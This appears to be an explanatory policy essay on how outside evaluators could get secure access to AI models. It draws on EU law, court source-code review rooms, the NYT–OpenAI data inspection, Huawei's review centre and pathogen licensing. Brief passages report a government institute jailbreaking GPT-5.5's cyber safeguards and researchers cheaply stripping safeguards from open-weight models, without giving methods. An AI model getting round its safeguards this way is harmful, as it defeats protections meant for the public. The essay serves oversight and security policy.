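So far, these arrangements have mostly depended on the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to using outside auditors.

Voluntary access can be generous. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools. But when access is voluntary, the company decides how much is enough.

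Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert testing, and that it worked against all of the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have legal duties to assess and reduce serious risks and to keep the models secure. They can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies in another way.

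Under the Code, a company both restricts and grants access to its models. It defines which attackers its security is meant to stop, including its own insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. It limits who can reach unreleased weights and runs background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change them. It also brings in qualified independent evaluators, unless an exception applies, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. After release, it gives some outsiders free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

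These duties can be compatible. An evaluator can test a version without safeguards through an API while the weights stay where they are, and the Code also mentions on-site access and company-provided hardware. The duties conflict when an evaluator wants something that would help a thief, such as full gradients. The company can then cite its security duty as a reason to refuse, and the refusal may be justified.

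Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself if the company's documents aren't enough to show compliance, or to investigate a serious risk to the EU. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Commission and its experts must protect trade secrets.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be:

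0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to announce a request for access, so the public might not learn of the early cases. The power may matter most as a threat, because a company that knows the Commission can demand access has more reason to cooperate with evaluators voluntarily. It also creates another group of outsiders who need vetting, secure computers and rules about where they can work next.

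### What "appropriate" access means

The "appropriate" access that the Code asks companies to give evaluators can mean best practice, the state of the art, or other processes that are more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to their three access levels:

| Standard in the Code | Access level | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | AL1, black-box | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
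| State of the art | AL2, grey-box | A significant increase in ability |
| More innovative | AL3, white-box | A much larger jump, or a release decision that depends on the results |

This gives evaluators something definite to ask for, but it is the researchers' interpretation and doesn't bind the Commission. Charnock and colleagues also expect the standards to change. Once one developer uses a method successfully, it can become the state of the art, and other developers then have a harder time calling it impractical. METR's on-site work at Anthropic and the enclave tests of Gemini could both have this effect.

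In practice, the developer first decides how much access is enough, because it controls the model and usually wants to release it soon. An evaluator can object, refuse the work or publish a list of what it couldn't test. The European Commission's AI Office can then judge whether the access was adequate under the AI Act. If the developer contests a fine, the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision, though the model will probably have been on the market for years by then.

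## How proprietary source code is inspected

Courts regularly make companies show their secrets to the people suing them. In a software case, the secret is often source code, the text programmers write to make software. Like model weights, source code can be copied perfectly, and its owner can't recall a leaked copy.

Suppose a small company claims that a large one's video player uses its patented method. The player's code may be the only proof, so the small company's experts need to read it. The large company worries that the experts will reuse what they learn.

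### The review room in a patent case

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a template for patent lawsuits, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. The two sides can change it, and its source code section is optional.

Under the template, the owner puts the code on a computer with no internet or network connection, in a secured room, usually at its lawyers' office. The experts can read and search the code there but can't copy it to any device. The owner may watch them, but only to check that they aren't copying. The experts' side keeps a record of everyone who has looked at the code.

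Experts can ask for paper copies of limited portions of the source code that they need for court papers, but not just because they prefer reading on paper. The template sets no page limit. If the owner thinks a request is too large, it can object, and a judge decides if the two sides can't agree. The experts' side has to keep the printed pages locked up and may not scan them.

Some companies want stricter rules. In a 2013 case described in eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, the court let Apple ban mobile phones from the inspection room, though Apple promised the experts a land line. The court also let Apple make them take notes on an encrypted computer that it supplied.

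Printing works as an egress limit, and it would protect weights even better than code. If a page holds 2,000 characters and each byte takes two characters to write out, a terabyte of weights would need:

10¹² bytes ÷ 1,000 bytes per page = 1 billion pages

A valuable algorithm might fit on one page, so the owner of source code has reason to argue over even a small request.

### Named experts and later work

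The template bars the other company's in-house lawyers from seeing the code. Its outside experts can't be past, current or expected future employees of either company or of a competitor. Before an expert sees anything, the side hiring them must give the code's owner the expert's name, CV and employer, and a list of the expert's clients and court testimony from the past five years.

The owner then has 14 days to object to the expert, and the two sides have another week to negotiate. If they still disagree, the owner has to convince a judge that the risk of harm outweighs the need for that expert. The owner can therefore object but can't veto, whereas an AI developer usually decides for itself which evaluators to admit. But it could take three weeks to reach the judge, which is most of a 20-business-day evaluation.

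An optional clause bars anyone who has seen the code from helping to write or amend patent applications on the same subject until two years after the case ends. Otherwise, someone who remembered a rival's code might draft a patent that covered it, perhaps without meaning to.

A similar rule could work for AI evaluators. Someone who learned how a company trains its models could agree that, for two years, they won't help a competitor train models, but they could still evaluate that competitor's models. This would restrict the small pool of evaluators much less than a ban on working at more than one company.

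The template also forbids the owner from labelling everything confidential. If the other side challenges a label, the owner has about three weeks to defend it in court or lose it. AI evaluators could ask for the same rule, with an independent reviewer in place of the judge. A developer could then no longer block a finding just by calling it confidential.

### When a secret gets out anyway

If an expert reveals code to the wrong person, the expert's side must tell the owner immediately, try to get the copies back and ask the recipient to sign a confidentiality agreement. A judge can also impose penalties.

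In 2014, a judge in the same Californian court ordered Quinn Emanuel, Samsung's law firm, to reimburse Apple and Nokia for legal costs after the firm sent Samsung an expert's report without removing all the confidential details. The report contained the terms of Apple's patent licences, not source code. A locked room wouldn't have prevented the disclosure, because the lawyers were allowed to have the report and made a mistake when redacting it.

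### The New York Times inspects OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other newspapers brought similar cases. To find out which articles OpenAI had used, the newspapers' experts needed to search its training data, which is secret and runs to hundreds of terabytes.

In October 2024, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved rules that the two sides had agreed on (*Stipulation and Order Re*, 2024). The experts worked in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices or another place OpenAI chose, using a laptop connected to a larger computer that held the data. They could visit during office hours, but OpenAI was to make a reasonable effort to let their searches run around the clock.

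Nobody could bring a phone, a camera or a drive into the room. The experts could type notes on a separate computer and take them away at the end of the day, under supervision. The notes could include statistics, such as how many articles a search found, but no training data and nothing in code. OpenAI could watch for copying, but only from outside the room, and it had to provide an unmonitored room nearby where the experts could talk and use the internet.

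Most requests involved some waiting:

| What the newspapers wanted | Notice or waiting time |
|---|---|
| A visit | 5 days |
| A new reviewer | 5 business days |
| Extra software on the secure computer | 7 days |
| A printout of some training data | Up to 7 business days for an answer |
| A discussion if OpenAI refused the printout | Up to 3 more business days |

A dispute over one printout could therefore take ten business days before a judge heard about it, or half of a 20-business-day evaluation.

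Other AI companies have agreed to similar terms. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) applies nearly the same rules to training data held by Microsoft. In a case authors brought against Anthropic, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) provides for a secure room and a computer without internet access. Authors suing OpenAI in California had to work on an isolated computer, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

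### The lost searches

In a joint letter with OpenAI in November 2024, the newspapers suing the company reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of work. They complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches while they were running. Their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days in the room and had found millions of the newspapers' articles, but didn't know how many more there were.

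OpenAI replied in the same letter that the newspapers' consultants had overwhelmed the system with badly written searches, and that the disruptions stopped once they managed its resources better. It also said they had asked for hundreds of irrelevant programs, including some that didn't exist.

On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines set up for the inspection. According to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*, OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the original folders and file names. In a letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the newspapers said they had "no reason to believe" that OpenAI erased the data on purpose.

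In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where they shouldn't have kept their results. OpenAI says no actual data was lost and the newspapers only had to run their searches again.

Repeating a search on this scale can take a while. If the data came to 300 terabytes and the computer could read one gigabyte per second, a single pass would take:

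300,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per second = 300,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 days

Both figures are assumptions, and a good index would make searching much faster. Whoever was to blame, the newspapers' work was on a machine that only their opponent could maintain. Someone evaluating an AI model on the developer's servers would be in the same position, so the two sides should agree beforehand where the evaluator's results will be backed up and who can delete them.

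### Whether the inspection was necessary

In July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) claim that OpenAI had already searched its training data for their articles when it told the judge in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search the data. They say they got the results nine months later. They want OpenAI to pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent in the room, which also involved many flights across the country.

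OpenAI denies obstructing the newspapers, accuses them of trying to "rewrite history" and says it has spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The newspapers' main evidence is an OpenAI employee's testimony, but most of it is blacked out in the public documents (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so outsiders can't judge who is right.

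If the newspapers are right, OpenAI made them spend months searching for something it had already found. An AI developer could similarly waste evaluators' time by not telling them that its own staff had already run the same test. This would be harder if evaluators could read the developer's internal test reports, which Charnock and colleagues include at their highest access level.

### Huawei's code and Huawei's products

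British reviewers spent much longer with the source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in 2010 to look for security flaws in Huawei products sold to British phone and internet networks. The centre, in Banbury, belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. But its staff generally need Developed Vetting, the British government's most thorough security clearance, and the board that oversees the centre reports to the government's National Security Adviser.

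In 2019, the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in how Huawei wrote and secured its software. It did not think that Chinese state interference had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The reviewers probably could not have judged Huawei's programming so thoroughly by testing the equipment from outside.

A more basic problem was that the board couldn't confirm that the code Huawei had given the centre was the code running in British networks. As Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explains, Huawei could in principle have shown the reviewers a clean version and installed one with a backdoor. The same equipment could also run different versions of the software in different parts of a network, so checking one machine might not reveal much about another.

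Network equipment runs a binary, the file that a compiler produces from source code. To check that the installed binary came from the source code they were shown, reviewers would compile that code themselves and compare the two binaries. But some compilers add details such as the time or a folder name, so two binaries can differ even when they come from the same code. Reviewers then have to work out whether a difference comes from these details or from a backdoor.

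The solution is to make builds reproducible, as with enclave software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted this for every Huawei product in the country, so that the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) could routinely check that binaries matched the source code, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported that in 2020, about ten years after HCSEC opened, there was progress on matching binaries but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

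This check should be easier for a model, because weights don't have to be compiled and attestation can identify which weights a server has loaded. But evaluators need to agree on the check with the developer before the evaluation, since a developer that already has a favourable report has little reason to add it.

The Shape of Code's blog post *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019) speculates, without giving evidence, that the staff's high clearance might have hidden another purpose, such as finding flaws for British spies to use. A foreign AI company could still have the same worry about a government institute that finds ways around its safeguards. An agreement could require the institute to tell the company about every flaw it finds.

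### California's voting machines

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned a review of the state's electronic voting machines. Researchers organised by the University of California examined systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Some teams read the source code, while others tried to break into the machines.

The teams had less than two months, but they found serious weaknesses in all three systems. For example, an attacker could infect one Diebold machine with malicious software that might spread to others across a county. Matt Bishop, who led the break-in teams, warned that they had probably missed other problems because they had so little time.

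The manufacturers objected that real attackers wouldn't have the source code or such free access to the machines. This resembles the objection to testing a closed model by fine-tuning it. Having the code makes an attack easier to find, but an attacker may be able to exploit the flaw without it.

California published the main reports and kept the details most useful to an attacker in confidential annexes. In August 2007, Bowen withdrew the state's approval of the systems, then reapproved them under stricter conditions. The manufacturers had a strong reason to cooperate, because they couldn't sell voting machines in California without approval. AI evaluators are rarely backed by that kind of power.

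### Who pays and who publishes

In a lawsuit, the reviewers work for one side. In the newspapers' case against OpenAI, the newspapers' experts have a strong incentive to look hard for copied articles, but they may exaggerate what they find. OpenAI's lawyers can question them about their findings. Much of the evidence may stay secret, since the case is meant to settle a dispute rather than inform the public.

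Huawei paid for the centre that inspected its code, which could have made the reviewers reluctant to criticise the company, but the board's reports were harsh. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company can pay for a review without controlling the result, as long as someone else decides what to publish. If so, Anthropic's right to approve SecureBio's report is more worrying than payment alone would be.

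### A model has to run

An expert can learn a lot about a program by reading its code on a laptop. Reading a trillion weights would tell a researcher almost nothing, because the numbers have no comments or function names to explain them. The researcher has to run the model, and the thirteen H100 chips needed to hold a terabyte of weights would in practice mean renting two servers with eight chips each. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, keeping them running for a four-week evaluation would cost:

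16 chips × 24 hours × 28 days × $3 ≈ $32,000

This is small compared with the millions of dollars OpenAI says it has spent on evidence in the newspapers' case. Fine-tuning a model this large or running many experiments at once would need considerably more hardware. An evaluator's agreement should therefore specify how much computing power the developer will provide, since a researcher with full permission but only one busy server could still run out of time.

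The hardware required to run a model also rules out the isolated laptop used in patent cases. OpenAI's arrangement for the newspapers, a laptop in a locked room connected to a larger machine elsewhere, is closer to what a model needs. But the developer would have to secure the connection, and its engineers would have to keep the servers running during the evaluation. An evaluator who wanted to hide test questions from those engineers would also need an enclave like the one Google and AVERI tried.

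## How laboratories share dangerous pathogens

A company can keep its source code in a locked room because experts only need to read it, but a microbiologist testing a plague vaccine needs live plague bacteria, usually in their own laboratory. Someone has to send them a sample. Because they could grow the bacteria and pass them on, governments control which people and laboratories can receive samples.

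In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture have run the program jointly since 2003.

### From registration to shipment

A university that wants to work on plague must first register with the programme, listing the agents it wants, the rooms it will use, the work it plans and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which covers only what the university listed. Adding a room or a new line of research requires an amendment, and the programme approved 960 amendments in 2024.

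Registration can be slow. The programme approved seven new applicants in 2024, but only one had applied that year, and another had been waiting since 2019.

The FBI then does a security risk assessment, checking electronic records for legal grounds to refuse each person access, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or being in the country illegally. The assessment is valid for three years and can support access at several laboratories, which helps guest researchers. A similar assessment could work for AI evaluators who move between companies. But this check is much lighter than the vetting in the SL5 draft, which includes interviews at the higher levels.

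Plague is also a Tier 1 agent, one of those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Since 2012, the Federal Register rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* has imposed extra security requirements on laboratories with Tier 1 agents. Among other things, they must judge whether each person is suitable before giving them access, and keep watching for problems afterwards.

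The university has to record where it got each sample, where it stores it, and who takes it out of the freezer and why. Inspectors can arrive unannounced to check. But an inventory is a weak defence against theft of something that grows. If a bacterium divides every half hour, ten hours is enough for 20 doublings:

2²⁰ ≈ 1 million

A thief could take a drop from a flask of pathogen culture and grow more elsewhere without any vial going missing from the freezer, and copying a weights file leaves even less trace.

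The programme has to approve the shipment before another laboratory can send the university its plague sample. It also requires prior approval for a few especially dangerous experiments, including some that would make an agent resistant to drugs. In 2024 it received two requests for restricted experiments and approved both.

The university also has to report any theft, loss or release immediately. "Release" covers accidents such as a needlestick or a spill, even if nothing leaves the building.

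### The programme in numbers

The 2024 annual report is the newest in CDC's list, *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. The table compares its figures with the programme's figures for 2023.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations at year's end | 226 | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,599 | 8,902 |
| People refused | 17 | 18 |
| Inspections | 197 | 196 |
| Reported releases | 215 | 273 |
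| Workers who became ill after a release | 1 | 0 |
| Reported thefts | 0 | 0 |

The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024, though laboratories cancelled 47 of them before shipping. It also received nine reports of losses. Eight resulted from record-keeping problems, and in the ninth the laboratory recovered the missing material.

Of the 273 releases, 190 happened at unregistered laboratories. These laboratories often test patient samples and may handle a dangerous organism before they know what it is. After the year's releases, 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment.

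According to the programme, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among their staff since 2003 and no reported illness among the public. That is a good record, but it comes from the regulator itself, and a careful theft might not appear in it.

The rules may also deter some laboratories. A 2010 executive order warned that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. The number of registered organisations has generally fallen since 2015, but the three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

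The list of agents changes too. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) removed three *Brucella* species from the list, effective January 2025. Laboratories had registered these agents with the CDC more often than any others, so registrations could fall without any change in security. A list of dangerous AI models would need revising far more often, because a leading model may be unremarkable a year later.

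### Smallpox at two sites

Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, is under much tighter control. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their stocks or handed them over. Only the CDC in Atlanta and Vector, a Russian state institute in Siberia, are now authorised to hold the live virus.

A WHO committee reviews proposals for research with the live virus, and WHO teams inspect both sites. The work has to serve public health, for example by improving tests, vaccines or drugs. Outside scientists have to work with one of the two laboratories rather than ask for a sample.

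Some virologists, including Grant McFadden, have argued that this agenda is too narrow and leaves out basic questions, such as how variola defeats the human immune system. Independent teams also have difficulty repeating experiments that only two laboratories in the world can do. Other critics think even this research is unnecessary and want both stocks destroyed.

Central custody has also left some samples unaccounted for. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found forgotten, decades-old vials of smallpox virus. Tests showed that some still contained live virus.

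A few years later, Canadian scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, variola, from pieces of manufactured DNA. WHO rules forbid building variola this way, but guarding the two laboratories that hold the virus can't by itself prevent someone from doing so.

A closed model's weights are more like variola, the smallpox virus, than like plague, because they can't be obtained from nature. A developer that has never shared the weights therefore starts out holding every copy. But a competitor may train a model with similar abilities a few months later, and securing the first model's weights would not restrict access to the new one.

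### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's research institute at Fort Detrick, had acted alone in the 2001 anthrax attacks. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for years and had every permission he needed to handle the bacteria. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

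Investigators had used genetic analysis to link the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests and used statistics. Other people had access to material from the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores without anyone noticing.

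The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government later cleared him and paid him millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker would probably have passed a records check. A panel of behavioural experts who read his psychiatric records after his death said his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. That is easier to say in hindsight, and a rule that disqualified everyone with a psychiatric history would exclude many harmless people and discourage others from seeking treatment. If the FBI was wrong, one of the largest investigations in its history couldn't reliably identify who had taken the spores.

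AI developers would face both problems. An evaluator with a clean record could still leak a model, and investigators might not be able to tell whose copy leaked unless the developer had marked each one.

### Why the H5N1 papers came out in full

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. The US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings without the details needed to repeat the work. Under this plan, public health officials and researchers who needed the full versions would get them privately.

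Nobody had a system for sharing the full H5N1 papers only with approved readers. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, check readers in many countries and store the papers securely. The countries where H5N1 was circulating had a strong claim to know which mutations to watch for, so the list of readers could have become long. Experts at a WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that such a system wasn't practical in the time available and favoured full publication after a delay.

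Limiting who could read a paper also raised legal problems. American export rules exempt openly published research, but a paper shared only with selected readers might lose that exemption and need a licence to go abroad. People could also have used freedom of information law to demand the government's copies.

In March, the board reversed its advice after the teams revised their papers. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions were one reason for the reversal, partly because Fouchier's team made clearer that ferrets that caught the virus through the air hadn't died from it. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

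The dispute suggests that a system for restricted sharing needs to be working before anyone has something urgent to share. An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model three weeks before a release won't have time to decide which outsiders may see the evidence, let alone vet them.

### Hazard levels for biological data

Biologists are now trying to build such a system for data. AI models trained on biological data can predict how changing a protein or virus will affect it, and some of that data could help a model design a more dangerous pathogen. More than 100 researchers have called for safeguards on the riskiest datasets (Iraola Iribarren, *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, 2026). Jassi Pannu, one of the scientists behind the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but not by anonymous download (*AI's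 big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biology | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed access, logs, download limits |
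| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or avoid detection | Verified identity, hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses transmissible, harmful or drug-resistant in people | Approval of each use, trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural ones | Screening in advance, strictest environment |

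At the top two levels, approved scientists would run their code where the data is kept, much as OpenSAFELY's users do with medical records. They could train a model there, but they couldn't take away the raw weights of a model trained on high-hazard data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat such weights as hazardous themselves. Checkers would screen other results for dangerous sequences and instructions before release.

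Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. They don't want the main funder of research to police it. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. Restrictions would be lifted for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. This exception makes sense, but it would remove the controls just when many people were producing new data on that pathogen.

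Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, did poorly on human viruses when its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people and other complex organisms. It improved when researchers fine-tuned it on the missing type of data. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that ESM3, a protein model, could often reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information, even though its developers had removed such sequences from its training data. The proposal also covers only new data, because nobody can take back what people have already downloaded.

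*BioTIER* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI models' answers. Anyone could ask about ordinary biology, and verified researchers could ask about more sensitive topics. Models would refuse to answer general users' questions about a very narrow set of the most dangerous topics. Biosecurity specialists could get access to these topics after extra vetting, to test what knowledge of them remained in a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet some users for access to advanced abilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

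### Growing a sample and running a file

A stolen pathogen is hard to use. The thief has to keep it alive, grow it and turn it into something that spreads, all without becoming ill or attracting attention. A biological design from an AI model is also hard to use. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), molecular biologist Steph Guerra, whose team cheaply removed the safeguards from open-weight models, calls getting information from a model "one small step" towards an attack, because the attacker still needs materials and has to build and test the agent.

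These obstacles may be shrinking. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, though making viruses still requires biological supplies. Federal agencies also sold export-controlled laboratory equipment to apparent resellers between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, according to GAO findings described in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*.

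Someone who steals weights needs much less than someone who steals a pathogen. At $3 per chip per hour, renting enough chips to run a trillion-weight model would cost about $48 an hour. If the thief wanted the model for hacking, they could start the same day. They could also give the file to thousands of people, who wouldn't have to learn how to keep a pathogen alive.

### Licensed laboratories for weights

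A licensing system for weights could copy most of the Select Agent Program. The regulator would inspect a laboratory's computers before the laboratory received a model, screen everyone with access and approve every transfer. Researchers could run ordinary tests freely but would need prior approval for a few, such as training a model on weapons data. These rules would fill many of the gaps in Meta's LLaMA licence.

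They wouldn't make it safe to share weights as widely as pathogens. Suppose one approved person in 10,000 would leak a model. With as many people as the Select Agent Program had approved at the end of 2024, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.9999⁸⁹⁰² ≈ 59%

The theft of a pathogen could be terrible, but a security programme can still keep the pathogen from almost everyone else afterwards, whereas a leaked file of model weights could spread to anyone.

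Licensing could therefore work for the weights of a dangerous closed model if only a few sites held them and researchers travelled there, as with smallpox. Each site would need protections against copying as well as a certificate. Letting credentialed researchers download weights more widely, as Özcan and colleagues propose, makes more sense for models whose eventual leak would be tolerable. Licensing laboratories to hold a model that anyone can already download would achieve little.

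No government appears to run such a system. The US Commerce Department came close in January 2025, when it issued a rule requiring export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The next administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. The licences would have covered only transfers abroad or to foreigners, not how an American university stored the weights.

The developer shouldn't be the only one to license researchers, because it could refuse those most likely to criticise it. In the United States, several agencies could share the work, as they do for pathogens. The institute that tests AI models could decide which models to list, the FBI could check people, and a security agency could inspect the computers. Congress would have to give them these powers.

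A national licence would also apply only within the country that issued it. WHO could help confine smallpox stocks to two sites because vaccination had already removed the virus from the wild and most governments no longer wanted it. But governments and companies do want the most capable AI models, so an international body would have trouble persuading them to keep the weights at two sites.
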